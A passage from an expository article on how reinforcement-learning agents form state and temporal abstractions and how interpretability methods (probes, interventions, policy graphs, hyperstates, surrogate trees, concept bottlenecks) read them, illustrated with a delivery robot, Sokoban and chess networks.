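| A | Reaches the customer: 6 points, run ends | Reaches a parcel locker: 2 points, run ends | 6 | 2 |
| B | As at A, but the houses are a different colour | As at A | 6 | 2 |
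| C | Leads to A: 0 points | Reaches a parcel locker: 2 points, run ends | 6 | 2 |
| D | Damages the parcel: −4 points, run ends | Enters a flooded underpass: −10 points, run ends | −4 | −10 |

An abstraction that preserves the dynamics can merge only A and B. It must keep C separate because a left turn there gives no immediate reward and leads to another crossing. But C has the same action values as A and B, so an abstraction that preserves action values can merge all three. One that preserves only the best action can merge all four, because left is best everywhere.

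At A the robot turns left to earn more, and at D it turns left to lose less. A robot with only the coarsest abstraction acts perfectly at both crossings but doesn't represent this difference internally. If the city drains the underpass and a right turn at D starts to earn 3 points, this robot can't change what it does at D without also changing what it does at the other three crossings.

The coarsest abstraction can also make the best policy hard to learn. Suppose the robot keeps one running average per action for all four crossings. Nine tenths of its left turns so far were at D and the rest at A, while nine tenths of its right turns were at A and the rest at D. Its averages are then

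left: 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 6 = −3
right: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.8.

It now prefers to turn right, which is the worse action at every crossing.

A neural network can use more than one of these levels at once. Its early layers can keep most of the detail, while its last layer needs only enough to pick an action. The groups are approximate in practice, because a network rarely gives two different inputs exactly the same internal value.

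### Why training favours abstraction

Reward usually depends on only a few of the distinctions an agent can observe. For example, ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 possible states, but if the best action depends only on whether the road is wet and whether the street is steep, the agent needs to distinguish just four groups of states. Training rewards the network for telling these groups apart, but not for telling apart the 256 states within each. The network can still keep the extra detail, so a probe may find information that has no effect on the action.

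Layers also let a network reuse an intermediate result with little extra computation. If the robot has to choose a street, a speed and a time to recharge, the network can estimate the risk ahead once and use that estimate for all three decisions. Errors in any of the decisions then help to correct the estimate. In AlphaZero's network, the same layers feed both the choice of moves and the forecast of the game's result.

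A shared variable can also help in situations new to the agent. If the robot has learned to avoid routes with a high risk estimate, it will avoid a street whose estimate is high even if it has never met that street's combination of a wet surface, a moderate slope and a low battery. *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning* calls abstraction essential for generalising from experience, exploring efficiently and learning from delayed rewards with limited computing power. But the benefit depends on the variable standing for the right thing, which is why the CoinRun agents could cope well with new levels and still run past the coin.

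These are reasons to expect abstraction, but they don't establish that a particular network uses it. A large network might instead combine thousands of narrow rules of thumb.

### One choice that governs many steps

A temporal abstraction groups actions over time. The robot might choose "go to the bridge" once and then make forty small steering decisions to get there. Researchers often call such a routine an option. It needs a rule for choosing actions while it runs and a rule for when to stop.

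Options make exploration far easier. With four possible moves at each of 12 steps, a robot has 4¹², or about 17 million, sequences to try. If it chooses among four destinations instead, and each takes four steps to reach, three choices cover the same 12 steps and it has only 64 sequences to try. Useful options are hard to find, however. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attempts to learn options by reinforcement learning often collapsed into useless ones.

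Kobayashi and colleagues looked for options inside sequence models, networks that predict the next item in a record from the items before it. The records came from expert agents that had to visit coloured locations in a certain order while avoiding walls. Some agents moved on a grid, and others controlled each joint of a simulated four-legged robot. The records contained observations and actions, but no rewards or indication of which location an agent was heading for.

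The model in the grid world had learned only to predict one step at a time, but a simple probe could read the agent's current destination from the model's internal activity. The probe's predictions became more certain as the agent's steps revealed more about where it was going. The destination is useful for predicting each step because it affects many actions in a row.

To test whether the model could act on a destination, the researchers trained a small controller for each one. The controller changes the activity e at one layer by

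e ← e + Ue,

where U is a table of learned numbers and the model's own parameters stay fixed. When the researchers switched the controllers on in the right order, the model completed a high proportion of tasks that were longer than those in its training and combined the destinations in new orders. A controller worked best near the middle of the network, although the probe could read the destination from the middle all the way to the end. By the later layers, the network has presumably begun to turn the destination into a specific movement, so changing it there is too late.

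The controllers had needed labels that gave the destination at each step. Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a second network to produce controllers without labels, and let it see the whole record, including the future, while it learned. At each step it blends a newly proposed controller code with the previous one:

new code = β × proposed code + (1 − β) × previous code.

β can take any value from 0 to 1, and nothing in training directly penalised frequent switching. Even so, β stayed close to 0 for long stretches and jumped to nearly 1 when the expert changed destination. An agent that learned by choosing among these codes had a high success rate on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the sequence model's individual actions failed, because random attempts succeeded only about once in a million.

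The result depended on how the researchers trained the model. When they trained the sequence model and the second network together from the start, most settings produced a single switch at the beginning of the record and none afterwards. So useful temporal abstractions do not appear automatically, even in tasks built from clear destinations. The model had also learned to predict other agents' actions. The experiments show that it represents those agents' destinations and that a controller can use these representations to steer it, but they do not show that an agent sets its own destinations.

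### Plans in a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned entirely from reward. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle on an eight-by-eight board. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible. The agent gains 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for each it pushes off, gains 10 for completing the level, and loses 0.01 at every step.

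The agent uses a network design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network has three layers with memory, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through its layers three times. The agent is model-free, which means its designers gave it neither a simulator for predicting the results of moves nor a procedure for searching through them. Bush and colleagues trained it for 250 million steps on 900,000 levels, after which it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

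They counted the agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its moves accordingly. They guessed that such plans would take the form of two concepts, each of which gives every square one of five labels:

| Concept | Label for a square |
|---|---|
| Agent approach | The direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" |
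| Box push | The direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" |

Both labels depend on what the agent does in the rest of the episode, so the researchers couldn't read them from the board and could fill them in only after the episode ended.

For each concept and layer, they trained a probe that reads the 32 numbers stored for one square and predicts its label. A larger version also reads the eight surrounding squares. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of probe on the raw board. Most squares are "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always guessing that. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the squares with a given label and is usually right when it assigns that label. These are the scores for the four directions, with internal activity taken from the second layer:

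| Concept and size of probe | From internal activity | From the raw board |
|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, one square | 0.82 to 0.83 | 0 to 0.23 |
| Agent approach, nine squares | 0.86 to 0.87 | 0.33 to 0.35 |
| Box push, one square | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0 to 0.31 |
| Box push, nine squares | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.40 to 0.42 |

The single-square comparison favors the network, because the raw-board probe receives only the contents of that square, such as a wall or a box, while the network's 32 numbers can include information from the whole board. The nine-square comparison is a little fairer, and the gap is still large. The researchers also tried 25 and 49 squares, which helped the raw-board probes more than the network probes. A copy of the network with random parameters would have been another useful comparison, because it also spreads information across the board.

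Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left in two steps, up in three". Probes that read a whole layer predicted the moves only slightly better than probes that read the whole board. The plan seems to be more like a map with arrows that show where each box should go without fixing the order of every step.

When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive rounds of computation, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, following the first route would have pushed a box down into a corridor, blocking the agent's way to another box. Over the following rounds, a longer route that worked replaced it. The routes also changed after the researchers added a wall in the middle of an episode. But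 when the researchers removed a wall and opened a shortcut, the agent sometimes kept to the old route.

These drawings are selected examples, and people are quick to see purpose in moving arrows, but two measurements support the same reading. First, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds. Over those rounds, the arrows predicted its later behaviour more and more accurately, on average across 1,000 episodes. Second, they built levels where the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. A search that works backwards from that box should take longer in a longer corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no waiting when the corridor had length 2, but three steps of waiting when it had length 14.

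### Changing the plan

A probe can read information that the policy never uses. Luo and colleagues found agents that took a worse move even when a probe could pick out the best one, and McGrath and colleagues warned that their chess probes measured only correlation. To test whether a policy uses the information, researchers have to change its internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes.

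Each single-square probe has learned a list of 32 numbers for every label, and a square's activity scores highly for a label if it points in the same direction as that list. Bush and colleagues added the list to the stored activity:

activity at a square ← activity at the square + the probe's numbers for the chosen label.

If the agent uses the concept, this should make it act as though the chosen label were part of its plan. The researchers designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result. They wrote "never" on the squares of the short route and one arrow at the start of the long route, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels with two routes for the agent and 200 with two routes for one box. As a control, they added random numbers of about the same size.

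| Layer | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results of random changes for the agent's path had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets of random numbers, so some of these changes must have diverted the agent quite often. Any disturbance along the short path may be enough to drive the agent away from it. The comparison is cleanest for the box's route in the third layer, where random changes almost never worked.

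In another 200 levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor, and the agent fails them all unless it gets time to wait. The researchers added an arrow pointing into the corridor, as though the plan already led through it. This change alone let the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed. That result is harder to explain as mere disturbance, because damage to a network might well make an agent take a detour but is unlikely to make it solve a puzzle. The effect also depended on the layer. In the second layer, the arrow for the agent's path worked very well, while an arrow for the box did no better than random numbers.

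The plans appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each checkpoint solved when it had to wait five steps before acting. Checkpoints with more readable plans gained more from waiting, as one would expect if the agent uses the extra time to improve its plan. This correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve together early in training. Early checkpoints also act erratically, which makes their future moves hard for any probe to predict.

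Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in networks of other sizes, a different type of network and a small version of Pac-Man. They chose both concepts to suit Sokoban, where the effects of a move are local and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Finding a plan would be harder in an agent whose memory has no such layout.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a chess program modelled on AlphaZero, normally combines a network with a search procedure. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and examined how the network chooses a move in a single pass. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player then makes the third move of the sequence, which completes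 or continues the attack. If the network looks ahead, this third move should affect its choice of the first.

Leela stores a separate set of numbers for every square. The researchers slightly altered each board, for example by removing one piece, in a way that greatly changed Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activity of one square from the altered board into Leela's calculation for the original. Copying the square where the third move would land sharply reduced Leela's preference for the correct first move. In the tenth layer, the average effect would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, had an average effect that would lower 50% only to about 37%.

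They also found a single connection that carries information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting it had an effect large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same part of the network at once had much less effect. A probe could predict where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random parameters.

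Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose positions that seem to require look-ahead and followed only one line of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about several lines of play, but that its look-ahead varies greatly between positions. So the same network may look ahead in one position and rely on simpler patterns in another.

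Even when look-ahead influences a decision, it may not determine the outcome. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified the move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which the move was right after some earlier layer but wrong in the final output. In 46% of these puzzles, the right line ended in checkmate.

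The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found once again made the right move less likely. But the last layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, while 87% of the puzzles required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activity in one late layer so that the opponent's threats counted for less, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the solution.

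The same alteration also solved about a third of the puzzles in another set, none of which any layer had solved before, so it must do more than restore solutions the network had already found. Any push towards aggressive play should help with puzzles, because the winning move is so often a sacrifice. The evidence for an override is still good, because the right move appeared in an earlier layer and was then replaced, but the 71.7% probably overstates how often caution alone was the cause.

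Interventions therefore only partly answer the objection to probes. They can show that a piece of information affects the decision, but other parts of the network may outweigh that information. Someone who found Leela's look-ahead and used it to predict the move would have been wrong in all 8,648 of these puzzles.

### Testing whether the abstraction level has risen

Suppose the delivery robot's owner has an early and a late checkpoint, and suspects that the late one decides by an internal estimate of risk. Test drives on many streets have shown which routes actually fail. The owner can train a probe to predict failure from each checkpoint's internal activity, train an equally simple one on the raw features, and compute

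gain = score from internal activity − score from the raw features.

For the box-push concept in Sokoban, the nine-square probes give an average gain of about 0.52 (0.93 − 0.41) over the four directions. If the robot's gain rises from 0.1 to 0.5 on the same streets, the later network probably computes a combination of features that the earlier one did not. A copy of the network with random parameters shows how much of the gain comes from merely mixing the features.

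The owner then has to change the estimate. Raising it for a safe street should make the late checkpoint avoid that street, and lowering it for a risky street should make the checkpoint go there. Random changes of the same size should have neither effect. The owner repeats the test on the early checkpoint, using a probe trained on that checkpoint's own activity. If the early checkpoint hardly responds, the estimate has become more important to the decision between the two checkpoints.

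A policy that decides by risk should also respond alike to streets that look different. Consider these three:

| Street | Slope | Surface | Parcel | Battery | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steep | Dry | Heavy | Full | High |
| 2 | Gentle | Wet | Light | Weak | High |
| 3 | Steep | Dry | Light | Full | Low |

Streets 1 and 2 share no features, while streets 1 and 3 differ only in the parcel. A robot that decides by risk should avoid the first two and accept the third. Street 3 is essential to the test because a robot that refuses every street would also treat streets 1 and 2 alike.

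The robot could still avoid streets 1 and 2 for separate reasons, just as left was the best turn at crossings A and D for different reasons. Copying activity between streets, as Jenner and colleagues did between chess boards, can help rule this out. If the robot avoids both streets because of a single risk estimate, copying that estimate from street 2 into the calculation for street 1 should change nothing, but copying it from street 3 should make the robot accept street 1.

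All of these tests start from a concept that someone has thought of. Kobayashi and colleagues' second network found the changes of destination without labels, but the researchers had built those destinations into the task, so they knew what to compare the results with. For other agents, the owner could group situations by how similar the agent's internal activity is, without starting from a concept, and would then have to work out what the situations in each group have in common.

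## When abstractions hide reasons, and methods for reading them

Suppose tests have confirmed that the delivery robot chooses routes by an internal estimate of risk. A list of Shapley values for wetness, slope, parcel and battery can then be perfectly accurate and still not tell the owner how the robot decides. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The decision runs through an internal variable that combines several features.
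2. The explanation divides the decision among the observed features.
3. Many different internal rules produce the same division.

If all three premises hold, the owner can't work out the rule from the explanation, and can't predict what the robot will do in situations where the possible rules lead to different actions. The interventions on the Sokoban agent's plans support the first premise for at least one network. Attribution methods satisfy the second by design, and the third needs a proof.

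### Three routes and two rules

Suppose three routes lead to the customer. Each is open with probability one half, independently of the others, and the robot can see which are open. Under the majority policy, the robot sets out if at least two routes are open. Under the proportional policy, it sets out with a probability equal to the share of routes that are open.

On a day when all three are open, both policies set out for certain. To compute the Shapley values, we need the average probability of setting out when only some of the routes are known:

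| Routes known to be open | Majority policy | Proportional policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Two | 1 | 5/6 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

If one route is known to be open, for example, the majority policy stays at the depot only when both of the others are closed, which happens a quarter of the time. The routes are interchangeable, so each one's Shapley value is the average of the three steps down the column:

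majority: ⅓ [(3/4 − 1/2) + (1 − 3/4) + (1 − 1)] = 1/6
proportional: ⅓ [(2/3 − 1/2) + (5/6 − 2/3) + (1 − 5/6)] = 1/6.

The two policies have identical explanations. If one route is closed, however, the majority policy still always sets out, while the proportional policy sets out with probability two thirds. Infinitely many other policies share the same explanation, because a robot that flips a biased coin each morning to choose between these two also gives each route one sixth, whatever the bias.

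A single explained decision is very little evidence, and a second one can separate the two policies. With two routes open and one closed, each open route gets 1/3 under the majority policy and 1/6 under the proportional one. Anyone who has the values for all eight situations can recover what the policy does in each by adding that situation's values to the average output, but they could learn the same thing by running the policy eight times. With many features, nobody can go through every situation. The usual summary, which ranks features by the average size of their values, doesn't separate these two policies because the three routes tie under both.

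Even if we know a network's output in all eight situations, we can't tell from the outputs which rule it uses internally. One network might apply the majority rule by adding up the open routes and checking whether the total reaches 2, while another might check whether any two routes are both open. Both would give the same outputs in all eight situations. They could differ if the city then installed a sensor that reports a partly blocked route as 0.5. With readings of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the first network sets out because the total is 2, but the second may stay at the depot because no two routes are fully open.

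### When an abstraction makes a policy easier to understand

People also use abstractions to explain their decisions. A doctor who says a patient is in shock condenses dozens of measurements into one word, and a colleague learns more from that word than from a list of how much each measurement contributed. Similarly, "the robot avoids routes that are likely to fail" is easier to use than a table with a row for every combination of features. On this view, a higher abstraction level can make a policy easier to understand, and the problem is with explanations that stay at the level of single features.

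AlphaZero supports this view to some extent, given the human chess concepts that McGrath and colleagues could read from its internal activity.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards representations that are alien to people. That may be right, but a layer that only has to pick a move doesn't need to represent who controls the centre. Information about threats also faded from AlphaZero's later layers.

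Whether an abstraction hides the reasons for a decision seems to depend on three conditions. People need a name for the abstraction, or at least a description that lets them recognise new cases. The policy has to use it consistently. If the robot's "risk" variable tracks slippery roads in the hills but crowds in the market, the name will mislead anyone who relies on it in the wrong place. Finally, someone has to be able to test the abstraction by changing the variable and checking whether the robot's choice changes as the name implies.

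When all three conditions hold, "the risk was high" is a better explanation than a list of Shapley values. If the abstraction has no name, the owner can still test whether the policy uses it but will struggle to predict its effect in a new situation.

### Teaching people an abstraction that has no name

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it by a list of numbers v, which gives every position a score:

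score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + …,

where the z's are the activity of one layer of the network.

No labels exist for an unknown concept, so the researchers used AlphaZero's search, which examines many continuations from a given position and selects one. They took the selected continuation and several inferior ones that branch off from it at different points. From these, they looked for a v with as few non-zero numbers as possible that gives higher scores along the selected continuation than along the inferior ones. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the comparison. They ignored pairs of continuations that the search rated about equally, because the choice between those may be arbitrary.

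To decide where to look, they compared the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. In two late layers, including one that leads to the choice of move, the activity varied in more independent directions for AlphaZero's games, even though the positions varied in fewer. This suggested those layers might hold something that human games do not bring out.

The candidate concepts then went through two filters. The first kept concepts that were teachable, meaning that examples of them helped another AI agent improve at similar positions. The second kept those that were novel, meaning that they contained information found in the network's activity on AlphaZero's games but not on human ones. The preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that the first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates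 and the second removed 27.1% of the rest. That leaves 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

The researchers turned the surviving concepts into puzzles and gave them to four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions. In one position, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook to continue the attack. AlphaZero withdraws the queen to the back rank and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This is slow and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the board, but admit that such labels oversimplify.

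After studying AlphaZero's moves in example positions, the grandmasters found its moves in new positions more often than before. The result is promising, but it only compares four people with their own earlier performance. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles or learning to expect quiet and surprising moves. It would be useful to compare them with players who had spent the same time studying AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. A grandmaster can also find the right move for a different reason from AlphaZero's, just as the two robots set out on the same day under different rules.

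Many of the candidates that the first filter discarded were probably noise, but the filter would also discard an abstraction that drives decisions and is hard to teach, which limits its use for someone overseeing an agent. The lists v belong to one network, so a retrained AlphaZero would need a new search. The puzzles would still be useful, since anyone could use them to check whether the new version still withdraws the queen.

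### Abstracted policy graphs

Other methods summarise the policy from outside. An abstracted policy graph groups states and shows how the agent moves between the groups. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) build one from a deterministic policy, its value function and a record of the agent's steps, with every state described by yes-or-no features.

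The algorithm first discards any recorded step in which the current policy would have acted differently. It then makes one group of states for each action and calculates for every feature in every group

importance = (average value if the feature is 0 − average value if it is 1) × √(p₀p₁),

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of states in the group with each setting. Suppose that among the states where the robot turns left, its predicted return averages 8 on dry roads and 4 on wet ones, and half the roads are wet. The importance of wetness is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. The algorithm takes the largest importance in any group, ignoring its sign, and splits that group by that feature. It repeats this until no importance exceeds a chosen threshold. Finally, it counts how often the agent goes from each group to each other group, and draws the results as arrows with probabilities.

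In the previous section, the robot turned left at crossing A to earn 6 points and at crossing D to lose only 4. The graph would normally put these crossings in separate groups because their values differ so much, as long as some feature distinguishes them.

Topin and Veloso tested the method on a simulated workshop where an agent makes a final product from parts, some of which require other parts. The features are the items the agent already has. In one small example, a group contained exactly the states where the agent had items 2 and 3 but not yet the final product, and the group's action was to make the final product. Items 2 and 3 were the two parts the product required, so a person could check the policy against the production rules.

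With 15 items there are 32,768 states. Given a tenth of the non-final states, the algorithm correctly classified features as important or unimportant over 93% of the time, and given 80%, it did so 98.7% of the time. The graphs also stayed small, growing more slowly than the number of items while the number of states rose from 32 to over a billion. A graph can also help predict what the agent will do several steps ahead. These predictions were reliable when the results of actions were certain, but when chance was involved they became gradually worse the further ahead they went.

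Topin and Veloso computed these policies with value iteration, which works out the values state by state from a known model of the environment, rather than with neural networks. A network's value estimates contain errors, which could lead the algorithm to split groups that belong together or fail to split others that should be divided.

The method can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose the robot's predicted return is 8 when its tyres suit the road and 2 when they don't, and every combination of tyres and road is equally common. The average is then 5 on wet roads, on dry roads, and with either kind of tyre. Both features have an importance of zero, so the graph puts well-equipped and badly equipped robots in the same group.

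Retraining is less of a problem for this algorithm than for most methods. It can reuse old records because it drops the steps the new policy would not take. Its running time is proportional to the number of steps and to the square of the number of features. But it needs the new policy's value function, and the old records may lack situations that only the new policy reaches. A small change in the values can also change which feature the algorithm splits first. Two graphs may then look different even though the policy has barely changed, so it is safer to compare them state by state.

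### Hyperstates grouped by attention

In *ASAP*, Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023) group states into "hyperstates" by which features the policy needs in them. Each hyperstate has an attention map, which gives every feature a number between 0 and 1. The method needs a record of states, a policy that gives action probabilities, and a baseline state that stands for the absence of information. They use the agent's starting position as the baseline.

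A small network assigns each state to a hyperstate, and the hyperstate determines the attention g for each feature. The method then replaces the feature's value by

masked value = baseline + g × (actual value − baseline).

If an obstacle is 4 metres away, the baseline is 20 metres and g is 0.5, the policy receives 12 metres. It receives the true distance when g is 1 and the baseline when g is 0. Training adjusts the groups and the attention maps to limit the change in the policy's action probabilities, the uncertainty about which group a state belongs to, and the total attention. A feature therefore keeps high attention only if the policy would act differently without its true value.

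The output is a set of hyperstates with their attention maps, example states and a graph of how the agent moves between them. In Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, the bird flapped mainly in two of the eleven hyperstates. In one of these, the policy relied on the position of the next two pipes and the bird's rotation, but not on its vertical speed. Bekkemoen and Langseth point out that rotation is related to when the bird last flapped, while speed changes immediately with every flap.

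To test the groups, they gave each hyperstate a single action and let the hyperstates play in place of the policy. They did the same with groups made by clustering the states themselves, and with groups made by clustering the activity in the policy's last hidden layer. The table gives the average return over 100 episodes:

| Task | Original policy | Hyperstates | Groups by state | Groups by internal activity |
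|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | −114 | −133 | −200 | −114 |
| Cart pole | 500 | 500 | 44 | 201 |
| Acrobot | −73 | −96 | −500 | −89 |
| Flappy Bird | 480 | 458 | 2 | 2 |
| Swimmer | 306 | 338 | 51 | 310 |

Hyperstates preserved most of the performance in every task. Grouping by internal activity did slightly better in two tasks but badly in cart pole and Flappy Bird, so clustering a policy's activity may not be enough to find its abstractions. Flappy Bird is hard because one mistimed flap ends the game.

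In the swimmer task, using the hyperstates produced more reward than the policy they are meant to explain. The higher reward can't be a sign of greater faithfulness, since a perfect copy would have produced the same reward as the policy. How closely their actions agree in each state would be a better measure of faithfulness.

Low attention is easy to misread as a sign that the policy ignores a feature. In the mountain car task, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, one hyperstate has zero attention on both position and speed. The policy acts there as it would at the start, so replacing both with their starting values makes no difference. In the three-route problem, the attention map can show that the robot needs to know about all three routes, but not whether it counts them or checks pairs.

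The method learns its groups, or hyperstates, for a fixed policy, so a retrained policy needs new ones. The researchers chose the number of hyperstates by hand after inspecting several runs, and the fifth hyperstate in one run may not match the fifth in the next. However, an owner can easily test whether an old summary still applies by masking observations with the old attention maps and checking whether the new policy acts the same as it does on the unmasked observations.

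### Surrogate trees and regressions

*From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) presents SILVER, a method that builds a surrogate from Shapley values. SILVER computes a list of Shapley values for each state, clusters these lists into one group per action, and finds the points halfway between groups, which should mark where the policy switches from one action to another. It then looks up the corresponding states and fits a linear formula that separates the actions. The researchers tested SILVER on two classic control tasks with agents trained by three learning algorithms, and report that the resulting policies were as effective as the originals.

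With only two actions, a point between the groups has an obvious meaning, but with more, a state can lie near several groups at once. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) therefore labels each boundary point with the action the trained policy would take there. In the maze game Ms. Pac-Man, nine actions give 36 pairs of groups, so the surrogate has only 36 points to learn from.

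Qian, Guo and Zhao's later method, in *ReShap* (2026), drops the boundary points. They run each policy for 1,000 episodes, record every state and the action taken, and fit three kinds of surrogate to the whole record: a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression, which computes a probability for each action. They still calculate Shapley values, but only to describe how the policy uses its inputs, not to fit the surrogates.

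The researchers trained agents with three common algorithms, called PPO, DQN and A2C. They then let the surrogates play and compared their returns with those of the original policies:

| Game and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
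| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| Lunar lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The A2C agents are missing for the first two games because they took the same action at every step, which any surrogate can copy.

Linear regression fails because it predicts the number of the action and rounds it. In the lunar lander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine, so a prediction that falls between left and right may fire the main engine.

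The last row shows why a surrogate's return is a poor guide to its faithfulness. The decision tree chose the same action as the DQN policy in 78% of states but earned less than half the policy's return. The logistic regression agreed with the policy in only 73% of states but earned nearly twice the policy's return. Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and agreement as secondary. This makes sense if the goal is to replace the policy with the surrogate, since the readable rule then makes the decisions. If the goal is to understand the original policy, agreement should come first, because a surrogate that lands the spacecraft better than the policy has left out whatever caused the policy's worse landings.

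Even with 78% agreement, the tree would match the policy for ten steps in a row only about 8% of the time if disagreements occurred independently. In practice disagreements tend to cluster, but an owner needs to know whether they fall on routine steps or on the few that decide the outcome.

A readable surrogate can also be meaningless. Atari screens are too large for a small tree, so an image-processing network first condenses them to 16 numbers. One path through the Ms. Pac-Man tree selects action 7 when the thirteenth number is above 0.81, the seventh is at most 1.97 and the eleventh is at most 20.08. This path covers 76,141 recorded states, and the policy took action 7 in 99.7% of them. The rule is easy to follow, but nobody knows what the three numbers represent. The researchers also had a language model put the path into words, but it only repeated the thresholds in a sentence. The explanation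 still relies on unnamed abstractions, which are now the tree's inputs instead of intermediate steps.

The lunar lander doesn't have this problem because its inputs are physical quantities. For example, one path through a tree leads to firing the main engine when the craft is falling faster than a set speed and is not rotating too fast in one direction. But the printed trees stop after three questions to keep them legible, while the returns in the table come from the full trees, so readers see a cruder rule than the one tested.

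After retraining, the owner has to record new episodes and fit a new surrogate. Shapley values are easier to keep up to date, using Beechey and Şimşek's FastSVERL method. For the lander, the owner can compare the old and new trees directly, since "falling speed" means the same in both. For Ms. Pac-Man, retraining may also change the image-processing network. The thirteenth number may then represent something else, so two identical trees could describe different policies.

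### Policies forced through named concepts

A designer can restrict a policy to deciding by concepts that people have chosen, instead of interpreting unnamed abstractions afterwards. A concept bottleneck does this by splitting the policy in two. The first part turns the observation into values for the chosen concepts, and the second part picks an action from those values alone. The delivery robot's concepts might be "slippery road", "steep street" and "battery too low for the trip". For each concept, the designer has to supply labelled examples or a program that computes its value.

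Delfosse and colleagues built Atari agents that work this way, and the agents' decision trees exposed the shortcut in Pong. The explanation is exact for the second part, because the tree makes the decision. It doesn't cover how the first part arrives at "slippery road", and that step may itself rely on a shortcut.

The choice of concepts limits the agent. If the robot has no concept for crowds, it can't learn to avoid the market on Saturdays, and it earns a lower return. Someone also has to define every concept, and the work grows with the environment. Bekkemoen and Langseth make this objection to an earlier method that described groups of states in plain language. Schut and colleagues go further and argue that attempts to force a machine's knowledge into human concepts have had limited success.

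A trained network can also get around the restriction. Suppose "slippery road" may take any value between 0 and 1. The first part could learn to output 0.90 on an ordinary wet street and 0.94 on a wet street with a crowd. A person reads both as "slippery", but the second part can treat them differently, so the robot avoids crowds without a concept for them. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 prevents this but also removes the difference between damp and flooded. The designer can test for hidden information by replacing the network's values with the correct ones. If performance drops sharply, the original values probably contained more information than their names suggest.

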